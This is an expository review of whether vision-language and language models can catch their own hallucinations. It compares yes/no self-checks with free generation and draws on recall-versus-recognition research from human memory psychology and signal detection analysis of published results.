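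In another experiment, Cacioli did not let the models answer freely, but measured the log-probability they gave to the correct answer and to their own wrong answer. In most conditions these barely differed, with a $d_a$ of around 0. When Cacioli replaced the models' own wrong answers with randomly chosen ones, $d_a$ rose to between 1.7 and 3.4. The gap is unsurprising, since a model tends to write answers to which it gives high probability, including its errors. Log-probability also reflects how naturally an answer is phrased, so a direct yes/no question might distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than these figures suggest.

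For image descriptions, the same selection would remove the easy cases. A model that can tell there is no giraffe in a kitchen will not write "giraffe", so the giraffe will not be among its own claims to check. Those claims will cover only objects that seemed likely enough to mention. POPE's adversarial set is meant to imitate such plausible errors, but it draws them from statistics of the image collection, not from the particular model's descriptions. As a model stops making obvious mistakes, the ones it still makes may become harder for it to reject, and its sensitivity to its own errors could fall while its descriptions become more faithful.

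## The view that a model's checks show which of its statements are faithful

A vision-language model uses the same image encoder and language model to describe an image and to answer yes/no questions about it. So when LLaVA-1.5 describes a dining table in a living room that has none, then correctly answers that there is no table, it presumably had evidence against the table when it wrote the description, but something else outweighed it. That was most likely the influence of language, since some words usually go together and each new word has to fit the ones already written. A short question leaves out most of that text, so its answer should follow the image more closely. Han and colleagues make this argument, and if they are right, a model can identify many of its own errors without outside help.

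### The pull of the surrounding text

Text in a conversation can override an image. In *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024) took questions about photographs, had ChatGPT write descriptions that contradicted the right answers, and placed each description in the conversation as if the model being tested had written it. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 answered 71% of the questions correctly with only the image, but 15% after a false description. GPT-4V, a much stronger model at the time, fell only from 60% to 52%. In a smaller trial, the researchers used errors that three models had actually made. After a description containing such an error, more than 59% of a model's answers repeated it, even on questions the model could answer correctly without the description.

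Newer models still have this weakness, to very different degrees. *MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on six-turn dialogues in which the user starts to ask about something that is not in the picture, builds on it for two more turns and finally tells the model to look closely at the image again. Qwen3-VL-32B got 60% right in the first turn, 9% in the fifth and 69% in the last. GPT-5 went from 68% to 49% to 78%, while Kimi K2.5 did not fall between the first turn and the fifth. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the false text suppresses the visual evidence without erasing it. The size of the recovery is hard to interpret, because the question changes each turn and the last one seems to be easier than the first. But the models clearly could still use the image after several turns of misleading text.

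These experiments show that false text can spoil later answers, but not that text caused the first error in a description. Hallucinated objects tend to come late in a caption, after the model has written a lot, which suggests that the earlier text might cause them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, suggest another reason: models mention large, obvious objects first and small ones, which are harder to recognise, last. When they told models to start with the least obvious objects, the hallucinations moved towards the beginning. Some of these errors therefore probably come from poor recognition, and the model has to answer a yes/no question using the same encoder that failed the first time.

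The same study includes a way to tell the two causes apart. The researchers gave the model its own caption with a blank grey image and checked whether it still predicted the hallucinated word. If it did, the word probably came from language. Asking the model yes/no questions about these errors, and separately about the errors it no longer predicted, would directly test the argument. If the argument is right, the model will deny far more of the errors it still predicted with the blank image.

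*TruthLens* (Wu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) also found that a simple linear classifier could separate real from hallucinated objects using the model's internal activations as it wrote each word. The probability the model assigned to the word separated them poorly by comparison, with an AUC of 64% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. After light training on 4,000 labelled images, the model could signal which objects were real with an AUC of 91%.

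That figure is less impressive than it looks. Allison Chen and colleagues found that, for the same model, an object's relative position in the caption reaches an AUC of 85% without using the image. The two studies prepared their data differently, but 85% is a fairer baseline than the 50% expected from guessing. Wu, Lai and colleagues also argue that the final layer is poorly suited to reading out the difference between real and hallucinated objects, because its alignment with that difference is only 0.015 to 0.024 on a scale up to 1. But a random direction in the 4,096 dimensions of LLaVA-1.5-7B would score about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, so these values are not unusual.

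An advantage of asking a yes/no question in a new conversation is that the caption is absent, so the answer cannot depend on where in the caption the object appeared.

### How often a "No" is right

Han and colleagues tested their argument by splitting models' detailed responses into atomic claims, each of which asserts one thing, such as that an object is present or that it has a certain colour. They turned each claim into a question and put it to the model that had written the response. A fixed template was enough for objects ("Is there a knife in the image?"), while GPT-4 extracted the claims about attributes and relations and worded the questions. The researchers then checked 100 answers per model by hand. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

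| Kind of claim | "No" answers that were right | "Yes" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 94% | 97% |
| Attribute | 80% | 82% |
| Relation | 77% | 74% |

They report similar results for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a later model. The object figures are strikingly good. Most objects in a caption are real, so if the model's "No" was right 94% of the time, it very rarely denied an object that was there.

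The table's six percentages are based on only 100 answers, an average of fewer than 17 each. The lower figures for attributes and relations also affected later results. When the researchers used the model's answers to choose between captions, adding questions about attributes and relations gave worse results than asking about objects alone.

### How many errors the model catches

A model can usually be right when it answers "No" and still rarely give that answer. Removing errors depends on the catch rate, which is the share of false claims that the model rejects, or one minus the false-alarm rate. An experiment by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, lets us calculate this rate.

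They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO photographs and used CHAIR to find the hallucinated objects. They then asked the model whether each of these objects was in the image and deleted the ones it said were absent. For example, one caption mentioned a clock on the wall, but the model answered "No" when asked "Is there a clock in the image?" The deletions reduced the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated (CHAIR<sub>i</sub>) from 14.3% to 9.3%, and the share of captions containing a hallucinated object (CHAIR<sub>s</sub>) from 49% to 36%.

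It would be wrong to conclude that the model caught 5 of every 14.3 false objects, because each deletion also reduces the number of objects mentioned. Take 1,000 mentions, of which 143 are false. If the model catches $x$ of them, then

$$\frac{143 - x}{1000 - x} = 0.093 \qquad\text{so}\qquad x \approx 55$$

The model therefore caught about 55 of 143 false objects (39%) and confirmed the other 88. The success rate was lower for whole captions, because a single missed error leaves a caption wrong. Of the 245 captions that contained a false object, only 65 (27%) ended up with none.

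The researchers did not ask about the objects that really were in the pictures, so the experiment doesn't show how many of those the model would have denied. In practice nobody knows in advance which objects are false, and the model has to check them all. With $\pi$ as the share of mentions that are true, the share of "No" answers that are right is

$$P_{\text{no}} = \frac{(1-\pi)(1-FA)}{(1-\pi)(1-FA) + \pi(1-H)}$$

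The catch rate is 39% in every row of this table. Only the assumed hit rate $H$ changes:

| Assumed hit rate | Real objects denied, of 857 | "No" answers that are right | CHAIR<sub>i</sub> after deleting everything denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.6% | 3 or 4 | 94% | 9.3% |
| 95% | 43 | 56% | 9.8% |
| 90% | 86 | 39% | 10.2% |

The first row matches the 94% that Han and colleagues found for objects. A model's "No" can thus be very reliable even if the model misses three errors in five. In signal detection theory, such a model has a $d'$ of about 2.4 and a criterion of about −1.5. It is so biased towards "yes" that it says "No" only when the evidence against an object is strong, so its denials are reliable but rare.

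The two studies' results agree less closely for "Yes" answers. After the deletions, 9.3% of the remaining objects were false, compared with 3% of the objects that LLaVA-1.5 confirmed in the check by hand. If both of the hand-checked figures for objects held for captions with 14.3% false objects, the catch rate would be about 82%, not 39%. Chance could explain part of this gap, given the small sample, and CHAIR's mistakes could explain another part. CHAIR counts an object as hallucinated if the labels and reference captions leave it out, even if it is in the image and the model is right to confirm it. The true catch rate may therefore be higher than 39%, but Han and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses a significant share of hallucinations.

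The catch rate also depends on the model, the images and the wording. *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (2026) describes a system that asked a vision-language model whether a video frame supported a claim. The paper reports that the model rejected none of 40 claims, including some that the researchers had made false on purpose. It confirmed that "the car in the video" was blue when the frame contained no car, and the reason it gave only repeated the claim. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports that models accepted 71% of wrong answers about medical images.

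### Training on the contradictions

Han and colleagues used the contradictions to train the model rather than to delete anything from captions. Such training needs only a rough signal of which caption is better. For each image, the model wrote three captions and answered a question about every object in them. In each pair of captions, the one with fewer "No" answers became the preferred example and the other the rejected one. The researchers discarded ties. This gave them 26,720 pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B, plus 19,844 from a similar procedure on longer answers to questions about images. They then trained the model with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred text more probable relative to the rejected text while penalising large departures from the original model.

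After this training, 10.3% of the model's AMBER descriptions contained a hallucination, down from 36.4%. The descriptions still covered 50.2% of the annotated objects, compared with 51.4% before, so the model had not simply learned to say less. That was a risk because a short caption gives it fewer chances to answer "No". Ranking captions by the proportion of "No" answers, which does not favour short captions in the same way, also worked, though less well. The yes/no answers evidently contained information about which captions were more faithful.

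The rise in yes/no F1, from 74.7 to 85.2, is harder to credit. AMBER's accuracy, precision and recall are enough to work out hit and false-alarm rates for two kinds of question. The figures below are a calculation from the published scores and do not appear in the paper:

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes, before training | 93% | 49% | 1.5 | −0.7 |
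| Attributes, after training | 77% | 24% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Relations, before training | 84% | 40% | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| Relations, after training | 49% | 13% | 1.1 | +0.6 |

Sensitivity did not rise for attributes or relations. The model only became more willing to answer "No". For attributes, this brought its criterion to the best point for a balanced test, and accuracy rose from 72.0% to 76.5%. For relations, the criterion moved past that point. Accuracy fell from 73.9% to 64.5%, and the model now rejected about half of the true claims. F1 still rose slightly, even for relations, because AMBER computes it for the "No" answers. AMBER's questions about whether an object exists all concern absent objects, so a lower criterion for "No" can only help on them. The model's false alarms on these questions fell from 28.5% to 8.3%, but the scores don't show how much of that drop came from better recognition.

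So training on the contradictions made the descriptions more faithful without making the yes/no answers about attributes or relations any more discriminating. Another result points the same way. The researchers also trained the model on the question-answering pairs alone, and its yes/no F1 rose from 77.7 to 79.9 while the share of descriptions with a hallucination rose too, from 29.4% to 33.6%. (This comparison starts from different baseline scores for LLaVA-1.5 than the main results, so the main drop to 10.3% may be from 29.4%, not 36.4%.)

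The gains were also much smaller for a stronger model. The share of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's descriptions that contained a hallucination fell from 26.6% to 25.2%, and its F1 rose from 86.5 to 89.2. One possible reason is that a better model makes fewer errors that it can recognise when asked. But the researchers used different training settings for each model, so this comparison can't confirm that.

Minghui Chen and colleagues built a more elaborate training method, OSCAR, on the same idea. It explores many ways of continuing a description, one sentence at a time. The model judges whether each sentence mentions anything absent from the image, and the probability of "No" becomes part of the sentence's score. After three rounds of training, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions containing a false object fell from 49.0% to 27.6%, and CHAIR<sub>i</sub> fell to 8.2%. The model's F1 on POPE, however, rose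 only from 85.87 to 86.22.

However, OSCAR also compares each finished description with COCO's object labels and gives no credit for overall quality if the description names an object that the labels lack. The model's judgements helped mainly when combined with these labels. In a single round of training, CHAIR<sub>s</sub> fell to 45.6% with the judgements alone, 44.0% with the labels alone and 32.0% with both.

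This contrasts with the large gains that Han and colleagues got from a model's own answers. The form of the question may matter. They asked about one object at a time, while OSCAR's question covers a whole sentence, which may name several objects, and a "Yes" means that something is wrong. The question takes another form in *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (2026), where the model labels phrases from its own captions and is prompted to answer "Yes" only if every object, quantity, relation and attribute matches the image. This should make the model stricter, which should raise the catch rate but also lead it to reject more true phrases.

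### Checking while writing

*Generate, but Verify* (Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) presents REVERSE, a method that trains a model to check its phrases as it writes them. The model learns three markers. One opens a phrase, such as the name of an object, and one of the other two closes it, marking it as confident or unconfident. To teach these markers, the researchers built a training set of 1.3 million samples from LLaVA's original training data. They marked correct phrases as confident, then made false versions of the answers, partly with simple rules and partly with GPT-4o-mini, and marked the false phrases as unconfident. The words inside false phrases were not training targets, so the model learned to flag such phrases without learning to write them.

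When the trained model writes a description, a program monitors the probability of the unconfident marker. If that probability exceeds a threshold, usually 0.003 for LLaVA models, the program goes back to the last confident phrase and has the model try again with more randomness. After ten failed attempts, it goes back to the start of the sentence, and it can also add a hint naming the doubtful phrase to the prompt. After 50 attempts, it stops and reports a hallucination it could not correct to the user.

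For LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIR<sub>i</sub> fell from 15.4% to 10.3% and CHAIR<sub>s</sub> from 50% to 37%. On AMBER, the share of descriptions with a hallucination fell from 36.4% to 30.4%, while coverage rose from 51.0% to 52.2%. Almost all of the drop on AMBER came from acting on the check by retrying, since training with the markers but without retries left the share at 36.3%.

The threshold works as a criterion. When the researchers lowered it to 0.0003, only 10.2% of the AMBER descriptions contained a hallucination, but coverage fell to 26.9%. The model avoided more errors by leaving out about half of the real objects it would otherwise have mentioned. A similar tradeoff appeared on HaloQuest, a set of difficult questions about images. At the usual threshold, REVERSE raised accuracy on questions with a false premise from 17.1% to 31.8%, but accuracy fell from 39.5% to 31.5% on questions whose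 answers were merely hard to see.

REVERSE supports the idea that a model can use its visual evidence to correct itself, but not the whole argument for short questions. The model checks its output partway through a description, with all the earlier text still present, so a check can be useful without removing that text. The model needed millions of marked examples to learn this skill, which did not carry over to ordinary yes/no questions. F1 stayed at 85.9 on POPE and went from 74.7 to 74.2 on the yes/no half of AMBER. The researchers point out that going back and trying again can do little for a one-word answer.

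Correcting an error also takes more than finding it. Wu, Lai and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to revise its own captions, given a list of the objects that their trained detector had flagged. They had set the detector to leave 95% of the real objects unflagged. CHAIR<sub>i</sub> fell from 14.8% to 12.2%, a modest gain for a detector with an AUC of 91%.

### A caught error is a disagreement

All these methods depend on a gap between what a model writes and what it would accept when checking. With yes/no questions this is logically necessary, because the model can catch a false object in its description only by denying something the description asserts. If its answers always matched its descriptions, it would confirm every hallucination.

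Even if LLaVA-1.5 had checked those 1,000 mentions perfectly, rejecting all 143 false objects and confirming all 857 real ones, 14.3% of the objects in its descriptions would still have been false.

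## The view that recognising and producing are separate abilities

If recognition and production are separate abilities, a model can be good at checking claims and still write false ones. This second view has a long history in research on human memory, where psychologists compare recall with recognition. In a recall test, people produce the words from a list they studied. In a recognition test, they see words and judge whether each was on the list. Asking a model to describe a picture freely resembles a recall test, and asking it a yes/no question about the picture resembles a recognition test, except that the model still has the picture available.

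### Recall as search followed by recognition

People usually recognise more words than they can recall. Walter Kintsch, and John Anderson and Gordon Bower in a paper of 1972, explained this by making recognition a step within recall. Someone who tries to recall a list first searches memory for candidate words and then judges whether each candidate was on the list. A recognition test supplies the candidate, so only the judgement remains. In the simplest form of the theory,

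$$P(\text{recall}) = P(\text{find the word}) \times P(\text{recognise it once found})$$

If people find 60% of the words and recognise 80% of those, they recall 48%. Recall can't exceed recognition, as long as a word is equally easy to recognise in both tests.

*A propositional theory of recognition memory* (Anderson and Bower, 1974) describes how people judge whether a word was on a list they studied. Studying the word "dog" creates a marker in memory for that occurrence, linked to whatever the person noticed at the time, such as the list itself, a gurgling stomach or a passing thought of a dog chasing a cat. At the test, the person follows the word to its markers and decides whether one of them belongs to the list. If the direct link to the list is missing, the person can still infer the answer, for example by remembering that "cat" was on the list too. Recognition is therefore a decision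 based on partial evidence, which is why people make it with varying confidence.

Several factors affect recall but not recognition, as the theory predicts if they act on the search. Tversky (1973) lists some of them in *Encoding processes in recognition and recall*. People who intend to learn a list recall more of it, but the intention has little or no effect on recognition. Similarity between lists hurts only recall, and grouping related words helps only recall. McDaniel and Bugg (2008) describe a similar division, in which information about how the words relate to each other guides the search for candidates.

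The best-known case is word frequency. Common words are easier to recall, but rare words are easier to recognise. People accept more rare words than common ones among the words they studied, and fewer among those they did not. Search followed by recognition can explain both effects. A common word such as "water" has links to many other words, so a search is more likely to reach it. But people have also met it in many other places, and in Anderson and Bower's model each of those occurrences has its own marker, which makes it harder to tell whether any of them belongs to the list. The recall advantage of common words is less stable and often shrinks or disappears when a list mixes them with rare ones.

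Under this theory, a vision-language model that was bad at answering yes/no questions would also be bad at producing claims, but one that answered them well could still fail because it searched badly for candidates. The theory also predicts that a model states a false candidate only if the candidate passes the check. LLaVA-1.5 wrote that there was a dining table and then answered no when asked about it, so while writing it evidently either skipped the check it used to answer the question or applied a much looser criterion. REVERSE, which trains a model to mark doubtful phrases and try again, can be seen as an attempt to add the missing check.

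### Words that people can recall but not recognise

Tulving (1968), in *When is recall higher than recognition?*, showed that people sometimes fail to recognise words they can recall, which shouldn't happen if recall includes recognition. Sixteen students learned 48 pairs of related words, such as "tooth" and "ache", until they could supply the second word of every pair when given the first, on two trials in a row. Tulving then gave them an alphabetical list of the 48 second words and 48 others that went with the same first words, such as "pick" (from "toothpick"). The students had unlimited time to check off the words they had learned. On average, they missed 4.6 of the 48 words they had just recalled perfectly.

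Some of the students' misses were due to caution. On average they wrongly checked only 0.87 of the 48 new words, a false-alarm rate of about 2%, and their hit rate was about 90%. Treated as the rates of a single observer, these correspond to a $d'$ of 3.4 and a criterion of +0.4. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, the students would have missed about two words and wrongly checked about two. Tulving argued that swapping the lists between two groups of students eliminated response bias, but swapping controls for a preference for particular words, not for a general reluctance to say yes.

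An experiment that Tulving and Donald Thomson published in 1973 produced a far larger effect. Hannon and Craik (2001), in *Encoding specificity revisited*, describe its four phases:

1. People studied weakly related pairs such as "whisky – WATER". Their task was to learn the word in capitals, and the instructions mentioned that the other word might help later.
2. They saw a new word that was strongly related to the studied one, such as "lake", and wrote down six words it brought to mind. "Water" was often among them.
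3. They circled any of their own words that they thought they had studied.
4. They saw "whisky" again and tried to recall the word that went with it.

In the last phase people recalled 63% of the studied words, but in the third phase they had recognised only 24% of the studied words they had written down themselves. The percentages cover slightly different sets of words, because people could circle only words they had written, but that alone is unlikely to explain the 39-point gap.

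Tulving and Thomson concluded that a cue works only if the person stored it together with the word. Water is something to drink when the word appears beside "whisky", but something to swim in when it appears beside "lake". Seeing a word again can therefore fail to bring back the memory of having studied it. *Using Self-Generated Cues to Facilitate Recall* (2017), a review, gives the same explanation: a recognition test presents the word without the setting in which the person learned it. The effect is well established, and Ozubko and colleagues (2021) cite studies from four decades in which people recalled words that they could not recognise.

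Anderson and Bower replied by dividing recall and recognition into steps. In recall, a person searches from idea to idea, checks each idea's markers and then finds the word for it. In recognition, the person goes from the word to an idea and then checks the markers. Both tasks include the check, but recognition can fail before it if the word leads to the wrong idea. In an experiment by Leah Light and Linda Carter-Sobell, people who had studied "strawberry jam" recognised "jam" less well when the test paired it with "traffic". Lynne Reder, Anderson and Robert Bjork repeated part of Tulving and Thomson's experiment and found large losses only for common words like "black", which have several senses. Changing the context caused no reliable loss for rare words like "rhinoceros", which have one sense. Anderson and Bower took this as evidence that the failures come from a change of meaning rather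 than a change of context as such.

Hannon and Craik tested a version of this explanation with 60 people. Some studied "woman" beside a word of similar meaning, and others studied it beside a contrasting word. They later wrote "woman" in response to a cue that was also either similar ("female") or contrasting ("man"). If a change of meaning causes recognition failure, people should recognise "woman" well only when the study word and the cue relate to it in the same way.

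| Studied beside a word that was | Later cue was | Studied words recognised |
|---|---|---|
| similar | similar | 46% |
| contrasting | contrasting | 53% |
| similar | contrasting | 46% |
| contrasting | similar | 32% |

The third row doesn't fit, because a mismatch there did no more harm than a match. Hannon and Craik suggest that similar pairs may also lead people to process the word more elaborately. So the shift in meaning explains part of the failure. The results rule out the simple claim that recall contains all of recognition, but they are consistent with the weaker claim that the two tasks share a checking step.

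### Two processes inside recognition

Recognition may itself combine two processes, which psychologists call recollection and familiarity. A person who recognises a man at a bus stop may remember meeting him at a wedding (recollection), or may be sure they have seen him before without knowing where (familiarity). Gardiner (1988) studied the difference with a technique Tulving suggested, in which people report whether they remember studying a word or just know that they did. The technique does not establish what the two processes are. Kihlstrom points out that Tulving took "knowing" to mean symbolic knowledge of the world, while Gardiner's use of the terms is closer to George Mandler's distinction between retrieval and familiarity.

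Andrew Yonelinas, who reviewed thirty years of this research in 2002, treats recollection as something that either succeeds or fails and familiarity as a graded strength. If $R$ is the probability that a person recollects a studied word, and $d'$ and $c$ describe familiarity, then

$$H = R + (1-R)\,\Phi\left(\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right) \qquad FA = \Phi\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right)$$

Recollection increases hits but not false alarms. Recall depends mainly on recollection, so someone with strong familiarity but poor recollection could do well on a recognition test and badly on a recall test.

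Yes/no data alone rarely show whether both processes are involved. For a person with an $R$ of 0.3 and a $d'$ of 1 for familiarity, the formulas give a hit rate of 78% and a false-alarm rate of 31% with a neutral criterion, and 41% and 2% with a strict one ($c = 1.5$). A single graded strength, with no recollection, fits both pairs equally well if the evidence for studied words varies about one and a half times as much as the evidence for new ones. Distinguishing the two accounts requires more points on the ROC curve or a different kind of evidence.

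### What a dissociation proves

That other evidence is usually a dissociation, a result in which one factor affects two tasks differently. In a single dissociation, the factor affects only one of the tasks. Intention to learn, for instance, affects recall but not recognition. A double dissociation adds a second factor with the reverse effect. Psychologists have used such results to argue for several separate forms of memory. Challis et al. (1993) describe how seeing the word "cheetah" makes people more likely to give it later when asked for the fastest animal. Reading a word also makes its appearance easier to recognise later, and they name dissociations as the evidence that these two effects are different in kind.

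One objection is that the method makes it too easy to propose new systems. *Larry Jacoby*, an appreciation of that psychologist's early work, notes that researchers can always account for an awkward dissociation by adding a memory system after the fact. Jacoby commented that Tulving and Daniel Schacter "have discovered the perceptual system" when they proposed a system for perceptual memory in this way.

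The logical objection is more serious, because a single underlying strength can imitate two. In this invented example, one hidden strength drives both tasks:

| Hidden strength | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 50% |
| Medium | 60% | 51% |
| High | 62% | 90% |

Task A levels off at a strength where task B has barely begun to improve. A factor that raises the strength from low to medium therefore seems to affect only task A, while one that raises it from medium to high seems to affect only task B. An experimenter who tested both factors would report a double dissociation, even though both tasks depend on the same strength.

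State-trace analysis, which Donald Bamber introduced in 1979, plots the score on one task against the score on the other, with one point for each condition. If a single strength drives both tasks and each score rises with it, all the points lie on one rising curve, whatever its shape. Two conditions can't lie on the same rising curve if one score is higher in the first condition and the other is higher in the second. Common words are recalled better than rare words but recognised less well, so no single strength of memory for a word can explain both results.

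A crossover like this shows that at least two quantities are involved, but not that there are two separate abilities. In the theory of search followed by recognition, the two quantities are how easily a person finds a word and how easily they judge it, and both tasks still involve that judgement.

Some results on vision-language models are crossovers too. LLaVA-1.5 had a higher yes/no F1 than CogVLM on AMBER but wrote more descriptions with hallucinations. When Han and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on question-answering pairs alone, its yes/no F1 rose and its descriptions got worse. But F1 depends on a model's criterion (how readily it says yes) as well as its sensitivity, so these differences in F1 may only reflect the criterion. A crossover between sensitivity, measured by $d'$, and the faithfulness of descriptions would be much better evidence for this view.

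### Three kinds of gap in language models

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, defend the view for language models. They argue that researchers should treat the production and the verification of facts as distinct capabilities, and they cite the psychology of recall and recognition as a precedent. They also complain that others use "generation-verification gap" for at least three different things:

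- A factual gap separates answering "What is the capital of France?" from judging whether it is Paris. The answer is objective, and the knowledge comes from identifiable training text.
- A computational gap exists where finding a solution takes more work than checking one, as with a large sudoku. The result is easy to score, but the skill draws on examples scattered throughout the training data.
- An aesthetic gap lets people recognise the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose without being able to write it. Language models can likewise prefer a stronger model's text to their own. There is no objective score for this.

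Describing a picture doesn't quite fit any of these. Whether a room contains a table is objective, as facts are, but the answer is in the picture rather than in the training text.

Davidson and colleagues measure verification in a way that allows for the base rate. If a share $\alpha$ of the claims is false, a verifier's accuracy is

$$U_V = (1-\alpha)\,H + \alpha\,(1-FA)$$

and they subtract from this whatever a verifier would score by always giving the more common answer. With one false claim in ten, a model has to exceed 90% to be of any use. They also define the gain when a model checks a single answer of its own. In the notation used here, with $\alpha$ now the share of its answers that are wrong, the gain is

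$$\Delta = \alpha\,(1-FA) - (1-\alpha)(1-H)$$

This is positive only if the model rejects more wrong answers than right ones. However, the main experiments use claims the researchers supplied, so their results are more relevant to tests like POPE than to a model's checks of its own output.

### Teaching models invented facts

Nobody outside a company knows how often a given fact appeared in its model's training data, so Davidson and colleagues made up 150 facts about politics, medicine, religion and other subjects of public debate. One was that a substance named Hoibalbali cures a disease named Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten plain statements of each fact and trained eight open models on these alone. The models were a small one (3 to 4 billion parameters) and a larger one (11 to 14 billion) from each of four families: Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2. After each pass through the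 statements, the researchers asked the model for the answer, such as the name of the cure, and separately asked whether a proposed answer was right. They put the second question both ways, "is the answer correct?" and "is the answer incorrect?", so that a habit of agreeing would not help.

In every model, verification improved before production. For a period, a model could judge the facts well above chance but could hardly state any of them. With more training the gap usually closed, sooner in the larger models, though the smaller Phi-4 model still had one at the end. The training loss, which measures how well the model predicts the sentences, fell smoothly throughout, with no visible change when the gap opened or closed.

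The researchers then trained the models further on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined slowly and levelled off at a much higher level. Verification levelled off higher in larger models and in those that had trained longer on the invented facts.

In a third experiment, the researchers changed the answer in every training sentence and continued training. The models soon gave only the new answer when asked for the cure, but when asked to judge answers, they accepted the new one and still accepted the old one. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. They point out that the training sentences never stated that the old answer was now wrong, and that real-world updates seldom state this either.

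The difficulty of the verification test depends on its false claims. Those that Davidson and colleagues describe combine an invented answer with a real question, such as whether Hoibalbali cures malaria. A model can reject that claim because it knows how doctors treat malaria, and it can accept the true claim merely because the two invented names have appeared together. Memory researchers use a harder test in which they re-pair items that people have studied. Here, that would mean asking whether Hoibalbali cures some other invented disease. Davidson and colleagues avoided such questions, reasoning that they have no well-defined answer, so the early success at verification may reflect something close to familiarity with a pair of names. A model that judged claims by familiarity would also accept both the old and the new cure.

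### One memory and two ways of reading it

These results show convincingly that a model's verification score can be a poor guide to what it can produce. They are weaker evidence that verification and production are separate abilities. If both skills use the same memory and verification needs less of it, verification should appear first as the memory builds up and disappear last as it fades, which is what the first two experiments found. Davidson and colleagues' own explanation, that the two skills need different amounts of exposure to a fact, is compatible with a single memory strength and a different threshold for each skill. State-trace analysis could test this by plotting production scores against verification scores. If the points fall on the same curve while a model learns the facts and while it forgets them, a single memory strength is enough to explain both skills.

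A single memory can also explain the third experiment, although that result looks like better evidence for separate abilities because the old answer was no longer produced but was still verified. The two tasks use the memory differently. To produce an answer, a model has to choose among candidates, and it tends to choose the strongest. To verify one, it has to decide whether that answer is strong enough by some standard. Davidson and colleagues draw the same distinction for older databases of facts, where ranking a true answer above a false one is a relative task and accepting or rejecting a single answer is an absolute one. If the old cure has a strength of 5, the new one has a strength of 8, and the model accepts anything above 3, it will always name the new cure but confirm both.

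Whether recognising and producing are two abilities or two uses of one memory, training can change what a model produces and leave its yes/no answers almost unchanged. The distinction therefore matters less than it might seem for predicting faithfulness from checking skill.

### Prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

To see whether larger models behave the same way, Davidson and colleagues used real facts that differ in how much people write about them. They asked models from OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 families for closing values of the S&P 500, scores of NBA games and winning lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. For each fact, they also asked the model to judge the correct value and a slightly altered one, such as a basketball score that was off by 1 to 10 points.

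The models were good at both tasks for recent share prices, which are widely reported. There was a gap between the tasks for older or more obscure facts, and the models could do neither for the oldest lottery draws. GPT 5.4 produced the right score for 50% of NBA games from around 2013. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of altered ones, which gives a $d'$ of about 2.0 and a criterion close to neutral. If its judgements are independent, then given a correct and an incorrect score for the same game, it will accept only the correct one in 70% of cases, only the incorrect one in 2.4%, both in about 10% and neither in about 18%. The 50% is not directly comparable with the acceptance and rejection rates, because someone who knows nothing can get half of the yes/no questions right but almost none of the scores. The gap alone therefore does not show that there are two abilities.

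The smaller models in each family were distilled, meaning they were trained to imitate a larger one. Davidson and colleagues report that distillation widens the gap. The table gives their averages over the three sets of facts, with the models at low reasoning effort. The last two columns are calculated from those averages and do not appear in the paper.

| Model | Facts produced | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | $d'$ | $c$ |
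|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 36% | 1.3 | −0.3 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 71% | 46% | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 49% | 71% | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 17% | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 25% | 1.9 | −0.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 44% | 0.9 | −0.3 |

Saying that the gap "widens" is misleading for the GPT models. The reported gap, verification accuracy minus production accuracy, grows from 28 points for GPT 5.4 to 39 for Nano. But Nano's gap is large because it produced nothing correct, and its verification accuracy of 39% is worse than guessing. The rates at which Nano accepted true and false claims also suggest some confusion about the questions, since a model that merely lacked the facts would accept both about equally often. In both families, the smallest model scored lowest on production and sensitivity, as one would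 expect if the two depend on the same knowledge. This counts against the strong form of the view.

The top two models, Gemini Pro and Flash, barely differed in production or $d'$, but Flash's criterion was closer to "yes". Davidson and colleagues see this as a sign that distillation preserves the acceptance of true claims better than the rejection of false ones. But distilled models are also smaller, and Flash Lite uses lower-precision parameters, so learning to imitate a larger model may not be the cause.

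Raising the reasoning effort from low to medium changed each model's production of facts by no more than one point, but its effect on verification varied. GPT 5.4 Mini accepted more true claims (91%, up from 71%) but also more false ones (57%, up from 46%), so its accuracy rose only from 63% to 67%. By the same calculation as before, its $d'$ increased from about 0.7 to 1.2 while its criterion fell from −0.2 to −0.8. The extra reasoning may therefore have improved its judgement while making it so much readier to accept claims that most of the benefit was lost. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite lost its leaning towards "yes", but its accuracy dropped from 67% to 63%. All these values of $d'$ are rough because they come from rates averaged over very different kinds of facts.

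Some of the judgements relied on a guess about who was asking and why, rather than on memory, because the model had no evidence about the claim itself. In one response, it accepted the lottery numbers given for a day in August 2002 because it reasoned that exact statements in such prompts usually match the data they come from. In another, it judged that equally specific numbers were probably fabricated.

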